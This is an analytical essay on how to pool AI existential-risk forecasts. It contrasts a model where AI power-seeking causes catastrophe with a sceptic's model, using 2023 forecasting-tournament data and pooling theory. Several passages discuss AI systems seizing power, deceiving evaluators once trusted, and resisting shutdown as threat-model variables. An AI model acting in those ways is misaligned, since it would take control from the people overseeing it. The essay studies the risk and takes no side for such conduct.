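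Other sceptics thought that power-seeking would have large drawbacks for the system itself. Dean argued that deception uses up resources and makes a system more complicated, so deceptive systems would tend to perform worse than honest ones, and that people would catch the early ones. Ash compared violent AI systems to predators, which choose their fights carefully because fighting is risky and uses energy. These arguments accept the logic of instrumental convergence, but add that grabbing power stops being useful for most goals if the drawbacks are large enough. This reply is presumably weaker for more powerful systems, since the drawbacks that make a fight a bad choice for a weak system may be trivial for one that is likely to win.

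One anonymous sceptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power "of course", but also expected it to have roughly human values, because people would train it on human data and build it from earlier systems that already had such values. This person would therefore reject M only because it requires the AI to be misaligned.

Several of the sceptics also emphasised how people would respond. James said that a positive finding from the evaluators would probably make developers work harder on alignment and safeguards, and Hank expected people to shut down systems that behaved in threatening ways. These responses add a variable between M and D that can break the causal link. The concerned participants were also aware that people might respond, as shown by the one who had belatedly thought about regulation, but they expected the response to help less.

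The two sides also arranged the steps differently. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the sceptics as listing everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying the probabilities to get a low number. Hank's list of this kind includes the creation of a superintelligence and its being misaligned or malevolent, so M is one of several steps. Teshi and many others on the concerned side instead listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplied those probabilities. Adding a step to the sceptics' list lowers the estimated risk, while adding one to the other list raises it. (Both methods are legitimate and should agree if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.) A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side's best arguments left out the claim that survival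 needs many things to go right. If the sceptics overlooked anything, it seems to have been this way of setting up the problem.

Some of the gap between M and D is due to how D is defined. The sceptics repeatedly said that it is very hard to kill everybody, and the study counted a collapse as existential only if it lasted at least a million years. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, roughly eight times their final figure for D. The concerned group's median was 32%. A modeller who chose a less extreme outcome would therefore get higher probabilities from the sceptics, though still far lower than those from the concerned group.

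The end date matters even more. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group put 35% on the period before 2100 and very little on the years after, whereas the sceptics put 7.6% on the period before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the rest of the millennium.

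They also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answers were 2045 and 2450, although three of the eleven sceptics said never, and some participants didn't think the change would necessarily be bad. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd or 23rd century. A sceptic like him leaves M out of a model of this century because he expects it in a later one. The figures for a thousand years include misuse and accidents, so they don't show how much of the 30% comes from power-seeking. But they suggest that a merged model needs a date for M, since a sceptic could give it a probability of nearly zero by 2100 and a substantial one by 2500.

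### Sceptics who argue against M in print

People who write about AI for the public don't usually fill in questionnaires, so we have to infer what they considered from their arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, clearly considered misalignment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they discuss it as one of several risks and argue that it deserves much less attention than it gets. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can remain in control of it throughout.

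Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish sharply between capability and power. A system can be extremely good at its work and still have only the access that people have given it. In an old thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to get the materials. They reply that nobody would hand important decisions to a system that had not proved itself on lesser ones, and that a system so literal-minded would fail at the lesser ones. They take more seriously the possibility that a system behaves well in tests and badly once people trust it. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on before and after release, with AI helping them to detect it.

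The sceptics' reply to the paperclip scenario is persuasive for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but much weaker for one that understands them and has other aims. Their case therefore depends heavily on the optimistic claim about detection. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy, in effect contradicts that claim.

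For the merged model, the essay is a considered rejection that applies at two points. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing and limited access make M less likely, and that the defences they recommend throughout society would make it less harmful if it occurred. They don't claim that its probability is zero, but they don't give a probability that a modeller could use either. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that such numbers have no sound basis. Pooling their view with Carlsmith's would therefore require inventing a number and attributing it to them, even though they object to such estimates.

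The podcast debates in *Why They Disagree* point to the same conclusion. The debaters disagree about what control of an AI system means, which would be hard if one side had never considered losing control.

### How far to trust these forecasts

Eleven people on each side are enough to show that some sceptics have thought about M and will give a numerical estimate for something like it, but not to show how common such sceptics are. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly and explained themselves well, then paid them to spend weeks on the subject. A sceptic who answers a one-page survey is much more likely to have left M out because she never thought of it or wasn't asked about it.

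The numbers for M-like events are also unstable. The organisers asked participants about the evaluators' finding twice, with very slightly different wording. In the ten-minute version, the median sceptic would have raised P(D) to 0.25% after a positive finding, and in the one-hour version to 1%. The concerned group's probability for the finding fell from 40% to 25%. Another question was about two incidents in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median for D given these incidents fell from 37% in the quick version to 17% in the longer one, so the incidents would have made them more worried than before in the quick version but less worried in the longer one.

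A deeper problem for a causal model is that the forecasts don't isolate an event's effects. The organisers asked for the probability of D "conditional on" an event, and most participants seem to have taken into account everything else that the event would reveal about the world. A forecaster might, for example, become more worried on hearing that the United States had passed strict AI laws because something alarming must have prompted them, without thinking that the laws do harm. In the same way, the tenfold jump after the evaluators' finding mixes what those abilities would cause with what they would reveal. The jump supports the view that the median sceptic sees some connection between M and D, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much risk an alignment grant would remove.

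Participants may also have pictured different events when answering the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when a question is about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that barely meets the wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found several of the definitions confusing, and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than those listed with it because it would take a team of human engineers. The organisers did not ask about combinations of events, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how strongly the indicators are correlated, so the study can't provide joint probabilities for M and W.

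All of these forecasts are from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so they predate several generations of more capable systems and the incidents of 2026. This matters more for the sceptics than for the other side, because they often said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory had. Their predictions of what they would believe after such a demonstration may be a poor guide to what they believe now. In the study, concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several of them then cut their forecasts within weeks because policymakers had started to pay attention.

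## Summing the variable out

The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a total for D first and split it into routes only when the organisers asked. This doesn't show that any careful sceptic's total already takes M into account, so a modeller needs to check with the sceptic before merging the two models. Someone who assumes that the total includes M may say that the sceptic has "summed out" or "marginalised" it. The same words also describe a routine calculation that always works on the concerned model.

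### Two operations with one name

*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* defines marginalisation as summing a function over all the values that some of its inputs can take. M has two values, so removing it from the concerned model takes a sum with two terms:

P(D) = P(M) × P(D|M) + P(not M) × P(D|not M) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 20%

Anyone who has numbers for M can sum it out, although the sum can take impractically long in a model with very many variables. The probability of D stays the same, but the smaller model can't be used to answer questions about M, such as how much an alignment grant would help.

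The claim about the sceptic is that her 0.12% is the result of a similar sum. If Pₛ stands for her probabilities, the claim is that

0.0012 = Pₛ(M) × Pₛ(D|M) + Pₛ(not M) × Pₛ(D|not M)

The concerned expert's formula computes a total from known numbers. In this one, only the total is known, and a single equation can't determine the three unknowns Pₛ(M), Pₛ(D|M) and Pₛ(D|not M).

Summing out a step never changes the total, so leaving out M can't explain the difference between the concerned expert's 20% and the sceptic's 0.12%. If a modeller filled the gap by assuming that the sceptic agrees with the concerned expert about M and left it out to keep her model short, the sceptic's total would also have to be 20%.

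More plausibly, she averaged over M using her own numbers. There is a good argument for this if she meant 0.12% as her estimate of the whole risk, because anyone with coherent beliefs about M and D must have a P(D) that satisfies the equation, even if they never wrote M down. The argument fits most of the sceptics in the 2023 study fairly well, but it doesn't apply to a sceptic who has never thought of M or who was estimating only the risk from W.

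### When one model summarises another

*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* gives an exact test for whether two causal models differ only in detail. One model "strongly dominates" another with respect to a variable C if it meets three conditions:

(a) C's parents in the other model are exactly the variables reached by tracing the dominating model's arrows backwards from C and stopping on each path at the first variable that both models contain.

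(b) Every path from an outside factor to C in the dominating model passes through one of those parents.

(c) If a modeller fixes all the shared variables except C at the same values in both models, C has the same value in both, whatever the outside factors are.

Suppose one expert thinks rainfall affects the harvest, which affects famine, while another draws a single arrow from rainfall to famine. The first model dominates the second with respect to famine if only rainfall affects the harvest and both models predict the same result for each level of rainfall. The second model is then the first with the harvest removed.

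Full compatibility then works like compatibility in Friedenberg and Halpern's method, with domination as the test. For each shared variable that at least one model explains, one model must dominate the other, and the merged model uses the dominating model's equation for that variable.

The paper proves that this kind of merging preserves each expert's conclusions. Given the same setting of the outside factors, a statement about one expert's variables is true in the merged model exactly when it is true in her own. So if two fully compatible models have the same outside factors, D happens under the same settings of those factors in both. If the experts also agree on the probability of each setting, they must give D the same probability.

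The example models give 20% and 0.12%, so the experts must disagree about what leads to D, how likely the background conditions are, or both. A sceptic might disagree only about the background conditions, accepting the concerned expert's whole causal story but thinking its starting conditions are rare. Her model could then pass the structural test.

The two models as they stand don't pass it. Each lacks the other's parent of D, so neither can dominate with respect to D.

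The paper's two famine experts disagree even though their models have the same variables. Both think rainfall affects the harvest, but expert 1 thinks political conflict causes famine only by damaging the harvest, whereas expert 2 thinks conflict causes famine directly and doesn't affect the harvest. If we hold the harvest at some fixed level, ending the conflict can prevent a famine in expert 2's model but makes no difference in expert 1's. Neither model dominates the other with respect to famine, and they also differ on the harvest, so they are incompatible.

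A third expert agrees with expert 2 but adds government corruption as a cause of political conflict. In this case, the extra variable only adds detail. The paper treats these two models as compatible, assuming they meet condition (c), and merging them gives the third expert's model.

The aid agency still has to choose between expert 1's model and the others. The paper's method starts with the agency's confidence in each expert, say 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and assumes that whether one expert is right is independent of whether the others are. It then discards every combination in which experts with incompatible models are both right, and the one in which no expert is right.

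| Experts who are right | Calculation | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

The four products add up to 0.56, so the method divides each by 0.56. An anti-corruption programme can work only in the third expert's model, which is also the merged model for experts 2 and 3. Those two cases have a combined probability of about 54%.

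With equal confidence in the concerned expert and the sceptic, the same method again gives D a probability of 10.06%. If a funder instead has 0.8 confidence in the concerned expert and 0.6 in the sceptic, the two models are weighted in the ratio of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The concerned model then gets 73% of the weight, and D has a probability of 14.6%, compared with 11.5% if the weights were proportional to the two confidences. The difference arises because the method in effect weights the experts by the odds that each is right, which are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1.

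Experts who attribute the same thing to different causes can still be compatible in a weaker sense. In an example about radicalisation in prisons, one expert attributes disorder to corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. The other attributes it to rapid growth in prisoner numbers, deprivation, and the use of inmates to help keep order. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* points out that they may have been looking at different factors. The merged model can include all six causes, but its equation for disorder is incomplete because neither expert has described what happens when both sets of causes vary together.

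M and W are in a similar position. A merged model of this kind would make both parents of D, but might not cover a world in which AI systems gain power and people also release a lethal technology.

This weaker merging relies on default values, which are the values that factors missing from an expert's model had in the setting she was describing. This changes what the sceptic's total means. If her model assumes that M stays at its default of not happening, her 0.12% is the risk in a world without M. If she instead averaged over M, the figure allows for the possibility that M happens. The 0.12% alone doesn't show which she did.

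### What a total of 0.12% implies about M

If the sceptic did average over M, her total still limits what she can believe about it. A catastrophe that involves M is a catastrophe, so

Pₛ(M and D) = Pₛ(M) × Pₛ(D|M) ≤ 0.12%

Her probability of M times her probability of catastrophe given M can't exceed 0.12%, so she can't think M is both likely and dangerous. If she gives M the concerned expert's 40%, her probability of catastrophe given M can be at most 0.3%. If she accepts his 50% for catastrophe given M, she can give M at most 0.24%. At least one of her two probabilities has to be below 3.5%.

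The median sceptic in the 2023 study was well within this limit, because the 5% and 0.20% given for developers trying to disable a power-seeking system multiply to 0.01%.

The limit is enough to compute a linear pool of D. If x is Pₛ(M and D), then with equal weights the pooled probability of a catastrophe that involves M is (0.20 + x)/2. The concerned expert thinks there can't be a catastrophe without M, so the pooled probability of a catastrophe without M is (0 + 0.0012 − x)/2. When the modeller adds the two, x cancels and the pooled probability of D is 10.06%, whatever the sceptic thinks about M.

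The pooled probability of D given M does depend on her opinion. If a stands for Pₛ(M), it is

pooled P(D|M) = (0.20 + x) / (0.40 + a)

The table works this out for four sceptics, all of whom have a total of 0.12%.

| Sceptic's P(M) | Sceptic's P(D\|M) | Pooled P(M) | Pooled P(D\|M) | Pooled P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 50% | 20.1% | 50.0% | 10.06% |
| 40% | 0.3% | 40% | 25.2% | 10.06% |
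| 50% | 0.12% | 45% | 22.3% | 10.06% |
| 100% | 0.12% | 70% | 14.4% | 10.06% |

So the pooled P(D|M) can be anywhere from 14.3%, for a sceptic who thinks catastrophe happens exactly when M doesn't, to 50.1%, for one who thinks M is very rare but always fatal. The sceptic in the top row agrees with the concerned expert about how dangerous M would be, so pooling leaves that figure unchanged. The sceptic in the bottom row is certain that AI systems will seize power and almost certain that people will survive it. She lowers the pooled figure more than any other sceptic in the table because a linear pool gives an expert's P(D|M) more weight the more likely she thinks M is.

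This range makes little difference to the alignment grant. Halving P(M) lowers the concerned expert's risk by ten percentage points and the sceptic's by at most 0.06 points, which is half of 0.12%. Unless the sceptic thinks that M makes catastrophe less likely, the average benefit is between 5.00 and 5.03 points. A funder who accepts equal weights could therefore evaluate the grant without asking her about M.

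A government that has just discovered large-scale power-seeking, however, needs to know P(D|M), and a 14% chance of catastrophe might call for a different response from a 50% chance. The sceptic's total can't narrow that range. If the modeller has no information about the sceptic's view of M, the pool doesn't give a definite value for P(D|M) either.

### McConway's theorem

The pooled total stays at 10.06% because linear pooling gives the same answer whether M is summed out before or after pooling. A modeller can pool the experts' probabilities for every combination of M and D and then sum out M, or let each expert sum out M first and then pool the two totals. In 1981 the statistician Kevin McConway proved that, when there are at least three possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only pooling rule for which the order never matters.

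If it never matters whether we pool before or after summing the variable out, the pooled probability of an event can depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event, not on how they divide it into smaller possibilities. With three mutually exclusive states, A, B and C, an expert who gives A 10% and B 20% gives "A or B" 30%, and the pooled probability of "A or B" must likewise equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B. Adding each expert's probabilities for A and B and then pooling must therefore give the same result as pooling first and then adding, and only weighted sums of the experts' probabilities do this in every case.

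With two states, such as D and not D, the pooled probabilities only have to add up to one. Geometric pooling meets this requirement, so the problem with it becomes apparent only when someone adds M.

A rule with this property could still mix in a fixed opinion that none of the experts holds. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, credit the statistician Christian Genest with showing that linear pooling is the only rule that has the property and also agrees with the experts whenever they are unanimous.

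Geometric pooling gave 1.70% when applied to D alone. To apply it to M and D together, the modeller has to assign the sceptic a probability for M. Suppose the modeller sets the sceptic's P(M) to 50%, as one might for somebody with no opinion, and treats M as independent of D.

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | 20% | 0.06% | 10.03% | 1.25% |
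| M but not D | 20% | 49.94% | 34.97% | 36.14% |
| D but not M | 0% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Neither | 60% | 49.94% | 54.97% | 62.60% |
| Total for D | 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.25% |

The geometric pool has fallen from 1.70% to 1.25%, although neither expert's probability for D has changed. Half of the sceptic's risk is now in the third row, to which the concerned expert assigns zero probability. The geometric mean of zero and any number is zero, so the pool discards that half.

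The geometric pool changes with the assumptions about the sceptic. It is 1.93% if she gives M a probability of 0.24% and agrees that M would be dangerous, and 1.73% if she gives M 40%. If she is certain of M, the pool rises to 3.35%, even though she thinks M is almost harmless. Her certainty eliminates the worlds without M, which held most of the concerned expert's probability of avoiding catastrophe.

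An analyst who uses geometric pooling could therefore change the headline risk by adding M to the spreadsheet and choosing numbers for the sceptic. This seems a strong reason to prefer linear pooling when reporting a single figure for D, but it isn't evidence that 10.06% is closer to the truth than 1.70%.

### What linear pooling gives up

With linear pooling, the result also depends on whether the modeller pools the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose that everyone, including the sceptic who puts M at 50%, learns that M has happened. The concerned expert's probability for D rises to 50%, and the sceptic's stays at 0.12%. Pooling these updated opinions gives 25.1%, but pooling the original opinions and then updating gives 22.3%, as in the earlier table. Geometric pooling gives 3.35% in either order.

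Statisticians call a pooling rule "externally Bayesian" if updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. According to Pennock and Wellman, Genest proved that no rule can have both this property and McConway's unless its result can differ from the experts' opinion when they all agree, or always matches the opinion of one particular expert. Elkin and Pettigrew describe the usual requirements for pooling rules as "more of an extensive wish list than a coherent set of desiderata".

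Linear pooling can also make events dependent when every expert considers them independent. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts agree that two events are independent. One expert gives each event a probability of 50%, while the other gives them 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives the events probabilities of 65% and 55%, so the probability of both would be 35.75% if they were independent, but the pool gives 36.5%.

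Geometric pooling keeps two events independent if all the experts think they are. But it generally fails to do so once the model includes a third event that depends on both, as in a merged model where M and W both lead to D. The two experts could agree that M and W are independent and still get a pool in which they are dependent. Pennock and Wellman prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no pooling method can always preserve a causal diagram's structure, even when every expert has drawn the same diagram.

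The connection makes sense if the linear pool means that one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which. M would then be evidence for the concerned expert's model, so it would change the probability of W wherever the two experts disagree about W. The connection makes less sense if the truth could lie between them.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) shows how this can be costly. In its example, someone thinks that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 10% and 50%, and that the tosses are independent. Averaging the two extremes gives a 13% chance of two heads in a row and a 17% chance of heads followed by tails. An opponent can offer two bets that are fair at those odds. If the coin's true chance of heads is 10% or 50%, the person breaks even on average. At any chance in between, they lose on average, by as much as $10 a round when it is 30%. Nobody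 can bet repeatedly on human extinction, but the example still shows that averaging two models' probabilities doesn't give the probabilities of an intermediate model.

Kyburg and Pittarelli object that a rule with McConway's property wastes information. Their example is a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors, and because he suspects that professors are eccentric, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and is certain that Nixon is human, while the other gives New Jersey 90% and is certain that he is an extraterrestrial. The man might reasonably weight the professors equally if he saw only their answers about New Jersey, but he should give the second professor no weight once he sees the rest of their answers.

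Strictly, this is an argument against fixing the weights before seeing the full answers. For any given weights, the linear pool still gives New Jersey the same probability in either order. But the argument matters for AI risk because two sceptics with the same 0.12% can have very different opinions about M. A funder could find one opinion much more credible than the other, which would be a reason to change the sceptic's weight and therefore the pooled figure for D.

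A more general objection is that a pool doesn't have to pass tests of this kind. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this objection to the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That is a fair reply to the claim that incoherence alone disqualifies a rule, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to publish a figure for D that depends on whether the spreadsheet includes M.

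## Setting the variable to zero

A modeller who doesn't know what the sceptic thinks about M may enter zero for it. This seems to add the least to what the sceptic said, and engineers calculate accident risk in much the same way.

### Why a missing cause might count as zero

A fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as the failure of a rocket's main engine, and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the undesired event the "top event" and the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause it "minimal cut sets". Analysts typically add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, so a cause that isn't in the tree adds nothing to the total.

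The sceptical model, drawn as a fault tree, has a single cut set, in which people release a lethal technology and nobody contains it. This cut set accounts for all of the sceptic's 0.12%, so the model gives zero probability to a catastrophe that involves M but not W.

A more general argument supports reading the model this way. No list of causes can be complete, and people don't usually assign probabilities to causes they consider absurd. If any unlisted cause might still have a substantial probability, 0.12% would only be a lower bound, and nobody could give a total for anything. Someone who gives a total is therefore claiming that their list includes every cause with a substantial probability.

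That is a good argument, but it supports less than P(M) = 0. It implies only that M adds no risk beyond what W accounts for, which would also be true if AI systems often seized power and people always took it back. The engineering precedent is also weaker than it looks. NASA's handbook warns that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not all possible causes. An engineer who received both experts' trees could put both cut sets under one top event and get about 20.1%. Leaving a term out of a sum gives the same total as claiming that the term is zero, but only the claim contradicts someone who later gives it a positive value.

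### Two meanings of zero

"Zero" can therefore mean that M won't happen, or that M would make no difference to D. If the sceptic means the second, P(D|M) and P(D|not M) are both 0.12%, and news of large-scale power-seeking doesn't change her estimate. If she instead gives M probability zero, P(D|M) is undefined in her model. Elkin and Pettigrew use the standard definition of a conditional probability, which divides the probability that both events happen by the probability of the observed event, and here both are zero. The sceptic might well have an opinion about what would follow from M, but we can't infer it from P(M) = 0.

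The table pools the concerned model with a sceptic who gives M probability zero, using equal weights.

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and D | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| M but not D | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| D but not M | 0% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Neither | 60% | 99.88% | 79.94% | 100% |
| Total for D | 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 0% |

In the linear pool, P(M) is 20%, half the concerned expert's figure, and P(D|M) is 10/20 = 50%, the same as his. The sceptic has therefore had no influence on the pooled estimate of how dangerous M would be. If she had instead given M a probability of 50% but said it made no difference to the probability of D, the pooled P(D|M) would have been 22.3%.

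A theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew attribute to Howard Raiffa explains the difference. If a group updates its linear pool on new evidence, the result is a linear pool of the members' updated opinions, with each member's new weight proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that member had given to the evidence. When M happens, a sceptic who gave it 50% has a weight of 0.5/(0.4 + 0.5), or 56%, while one who gave it almost no probability has almost no weight left.

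Elkin and Pettigrew think this is often appropriate. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing, but Daniel thought a horse called Sugar had very likely won yesterday's race and Fang thought it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, and it seems natural to give his opinion more weight on today's race.

The comparison fits M less well. Whether AI systems will seek power depends mostly on how developers train them, whereas whether people would regain control depends largely on institutions, and someone can be wrong about the first and well informed about the second. The median sceptic in the 2023 study had a view on the second question, and put the risk of catastrophe after M-like events at 1% or less. A modeller who enters zero for M discards that view, which a government would want to hear if it had just discovered large-scale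 power-seeking.

### How a zero becomes a veto

The geometric pool's zero for D is stranger, because even the more optimistic expert puts the risk at 0.12%. The pool gives zero because each expert rules out the other's route to catastrophe. The sceptic assigns zero probability to both states that contain M, and the concerned expert assigns zero to a catastrophe without M. That leaves only the state with neither M nor D.

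*Boundedness* is the requirement that a pooled probability lie between the lowest and highest individual probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew show that geometric pooling can violate it even when no probability is zero. In their example, two forecasters both put the chance of a dry day at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over the three outcomes (dry, light rain and heavy rain) gives a dry day slightly more than 50%. A result outside the range can be sensible when people have separate grounds for the same conclusion, as with two doctors who are 97% and 96% sure of a dosage and each become surer on hearing from the other. But the concerned expert has given nobody a reason to think that the risk is below 0.12%.

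*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a general "veto effect" in which the geometric pool gives an outcome probability zero if any member with positive weight does. The size of the weight doesn't matter, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Even if the funder gave the concerned expert 99% of the weight and the sceptic 1%, the pool would rule out M. The paper presents the veto as a protection for members who detest an outcome. This makes sense if the pool decides what a group will do, but a forecaster who gives M probability zero isn't trying to forbid it.

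The problem remains even if the concerned expert puts P(D|not M) at 0.1% instead of zero, which was only chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The sceptic's veto on M still stands, so the pool is a compromise between their opinions about a world without power-seeking, and P(D) is 0.11%. That is below both experts' totals and leaves out almost all of the concerned expert's worry.

A veto can also be right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. If one expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it, the monster is almost certainly under the third. Geometric pooling can give the same answer, while linear pooling gives the third bed a probability of only 49.98%.

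Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, discuss a result by Baccelli and Stewart that makes this precise. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and each then rules out some states of the world by observation. If they pool their new opinions geometrically over those states, they get the same answer as one person who started with the same probabilities and saw all the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is tossed twice. One person sees only that the first toss was heads, and the other sees only that the second was tails. The geometric pool gives heads-then-tails 100%, as it should. The linear pool gives it only a third, and gives a third each to heads-heads and tails-tails, although one person has ruled out each of these.

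The result holds because every zero in it records an observation. Nobody has observed that the rest of the century is free of power-seeking, so the sceptic's zero, if it is hers at all, comes from her starting assumptions. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when two people start from different assumptions, geometric pooling combines those assumptions as well as the evidence, so a zero that was there from the start acts as a veto without any observation to support it. They also point out that asking people what they have seen is usually easier than collecting their probabilities for every state. If the sceptic has evidence against M, the modeller should ask for it.

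The geometric pool also requires the experts to agree that at least one state is possible. Here, both consider it possible that neither M nor D happens. If the concerned expert were certain of M and the sceptic certain of its absence, the pooled value of every state would be zero, and the values couldn't be rescaled to sum to one.

### A tiny probability instead

The usual repair is to replace the sceptic's zero with a very small number. Suppose the modeller leaves her 0.12% for a catastrophe without M as it was, ascribes some small P(M) to her and borrows the concerned expert's 50% for P(D|M). If P(M) is one in a thousand, she now gives 0.05% to "M and D" and 0.05% to "M but not D". The concerned expert gives each of them 20%, so the geometric mean for each is

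√(0.20 × 0.0005) = 0.01

The mean for "neither" is about 0.774, and "D but not M" is still zero because of the concerned expert's veto. The pooled P(D) is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.774), or about 1.26%. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| P(M) ascribed to the sceptic | Her total for D | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.62% | 10.31% | 3.79% |
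| One in a thousand | 0.17% | 10.09% | 1.26% |
| One in a million | 0.12% | 10.06% | 0.04% |
| One in a billion | 0.12% | 10.06% | 0.001% |

Lowering P(M) from one in a thousand to one in a million changes the sceptic's total by 0.05 percentage points but divides the geometric pool by about thirty. If P(M) is below roughly one in 115,000, the pool is again lower than either expert's estimate of D. One in a billion is the most extreme claim in the table, though a modeller might choose it because it seems the most faithful to a sceptic who never mentioned M.

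The borrowed 50% is just as arbitrary. If the modeller decides that the sceptic meant the other kind of zero and sets her P(D|M) to 0.12%, a P(M) of one in a thousand gives a geometric pool of 0.06% instead of 1.26%, and none of these figures comes from anything she said.

Geometric pooling reacts strongly to numbers near zero, as pooling the two totals for D showed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that this favors linear pooling when some of the opinions may be unreliable, because one bad source can shift a geometric pool by any amount.

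The same essay questions whether a near-zero probability is always informative. Suppose two experts forecast the sequence of twenty coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert presumably has a reason for singling it out, whereas the first expert's low number only reflects how many sequences there are. A linear pool gives that sequence about 5%, and a geometric pool about 0.03%. The AI sceptic's small number is informative if she studied power-seeking and found it very improbable, but not if the modeller supplied it because she hadn't mentioned M.

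### Cromwell's rule

Many statisticians and philosophers would object to assigning a probability of zero, even before pooling. Cromwell's rule, as stated in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, reserves probability zero for logical falsehoods and probability one for logical truths. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Philosophers call a closely related principle regularity.

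The main argument for the rule is about learning. Pruss (2021) sets it out in a line of algebra. If H is a hypothesis and E is some evidence with a probability above zero, then

P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E) ≤ P(H)/P(E)

and if P(H) is zero, so is P(H|E). Someone who starts with P(M) = 0 must treat every report of an AI system seizing power as a false alarm, however many reports arrive. Dennis Lindley wrote of such a person, in a passage that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes, that "he will never be influenced by any data, which is surely absurd". A tiny probability avoids this. Someone who starts at one in a million and receives a report that is a thousand times likelier if M has happened moves to about 0.1%, and a second, independent report of the same strength takes them to about 50%.

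*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* offers a second argument, about betting.

This 2018 essay shows that anyone who breaks the rule will consider some set of bets fair even though it could lose them money and could never make them any. For instance, a person with P(M) = 0 should be willing to give away a ticket that pays £10 if M happens. This argument is weaker than the usual betting arguments, in which the loss is guaranteed. It is also unlikely to persuade a sceptic who is certain that M won't happen, since she doesn't think the loss is possible.

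The best-known objections come from infinite cases. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012), Pruss mentions an infinitely thin dart that hits one exact point on a board, and a coin that lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses. Both events are possible, but standard probability theory gives them probability zero. Some philosophers reply that such events have infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Pruss argues that this doesn't work in general, and Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences* (2014), argues that the reply is popular because of two mistakes. These objections give little support to setting M's probability to zero, because M is one of two possibilities, not one of infinitely many.

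A more relevant difficulty is what "impossible" means. Easwaran defines regularity relative to a person, so that a rational agent gives a proposition probability zero only if it is false in every possibility she leaves open. On that definition, a sceptic who has ruled out M may give it zero, and a critic has to challenge her certainty rather than the zero. But the sceptics' median answers about M-like events in the 2023 study were all above zero, and a sceptic who only left M out of her model hasn't claimed to have ruled it out.

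Cromwell's rule therefore gives the modeller a good reason not to enter zero on her behalf. It doesn't help in choosing another value, because one in a thousand and one in a billion both satisfy it.

### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers have long known that adding up the risks from a list of causes can mislead. The original *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) describes an analyst who considers only events with a probability of about one in a thousand or more. Adding backup components brings the calculated risk down to one in a million. But events outside the analysis, with probabilities of around one in ten thousand, now account for most of the risk, and the system is about a hundred times less safe than the analyst believes. According to the handbook, when a calculation produces a figure like 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail "in a way not considered".

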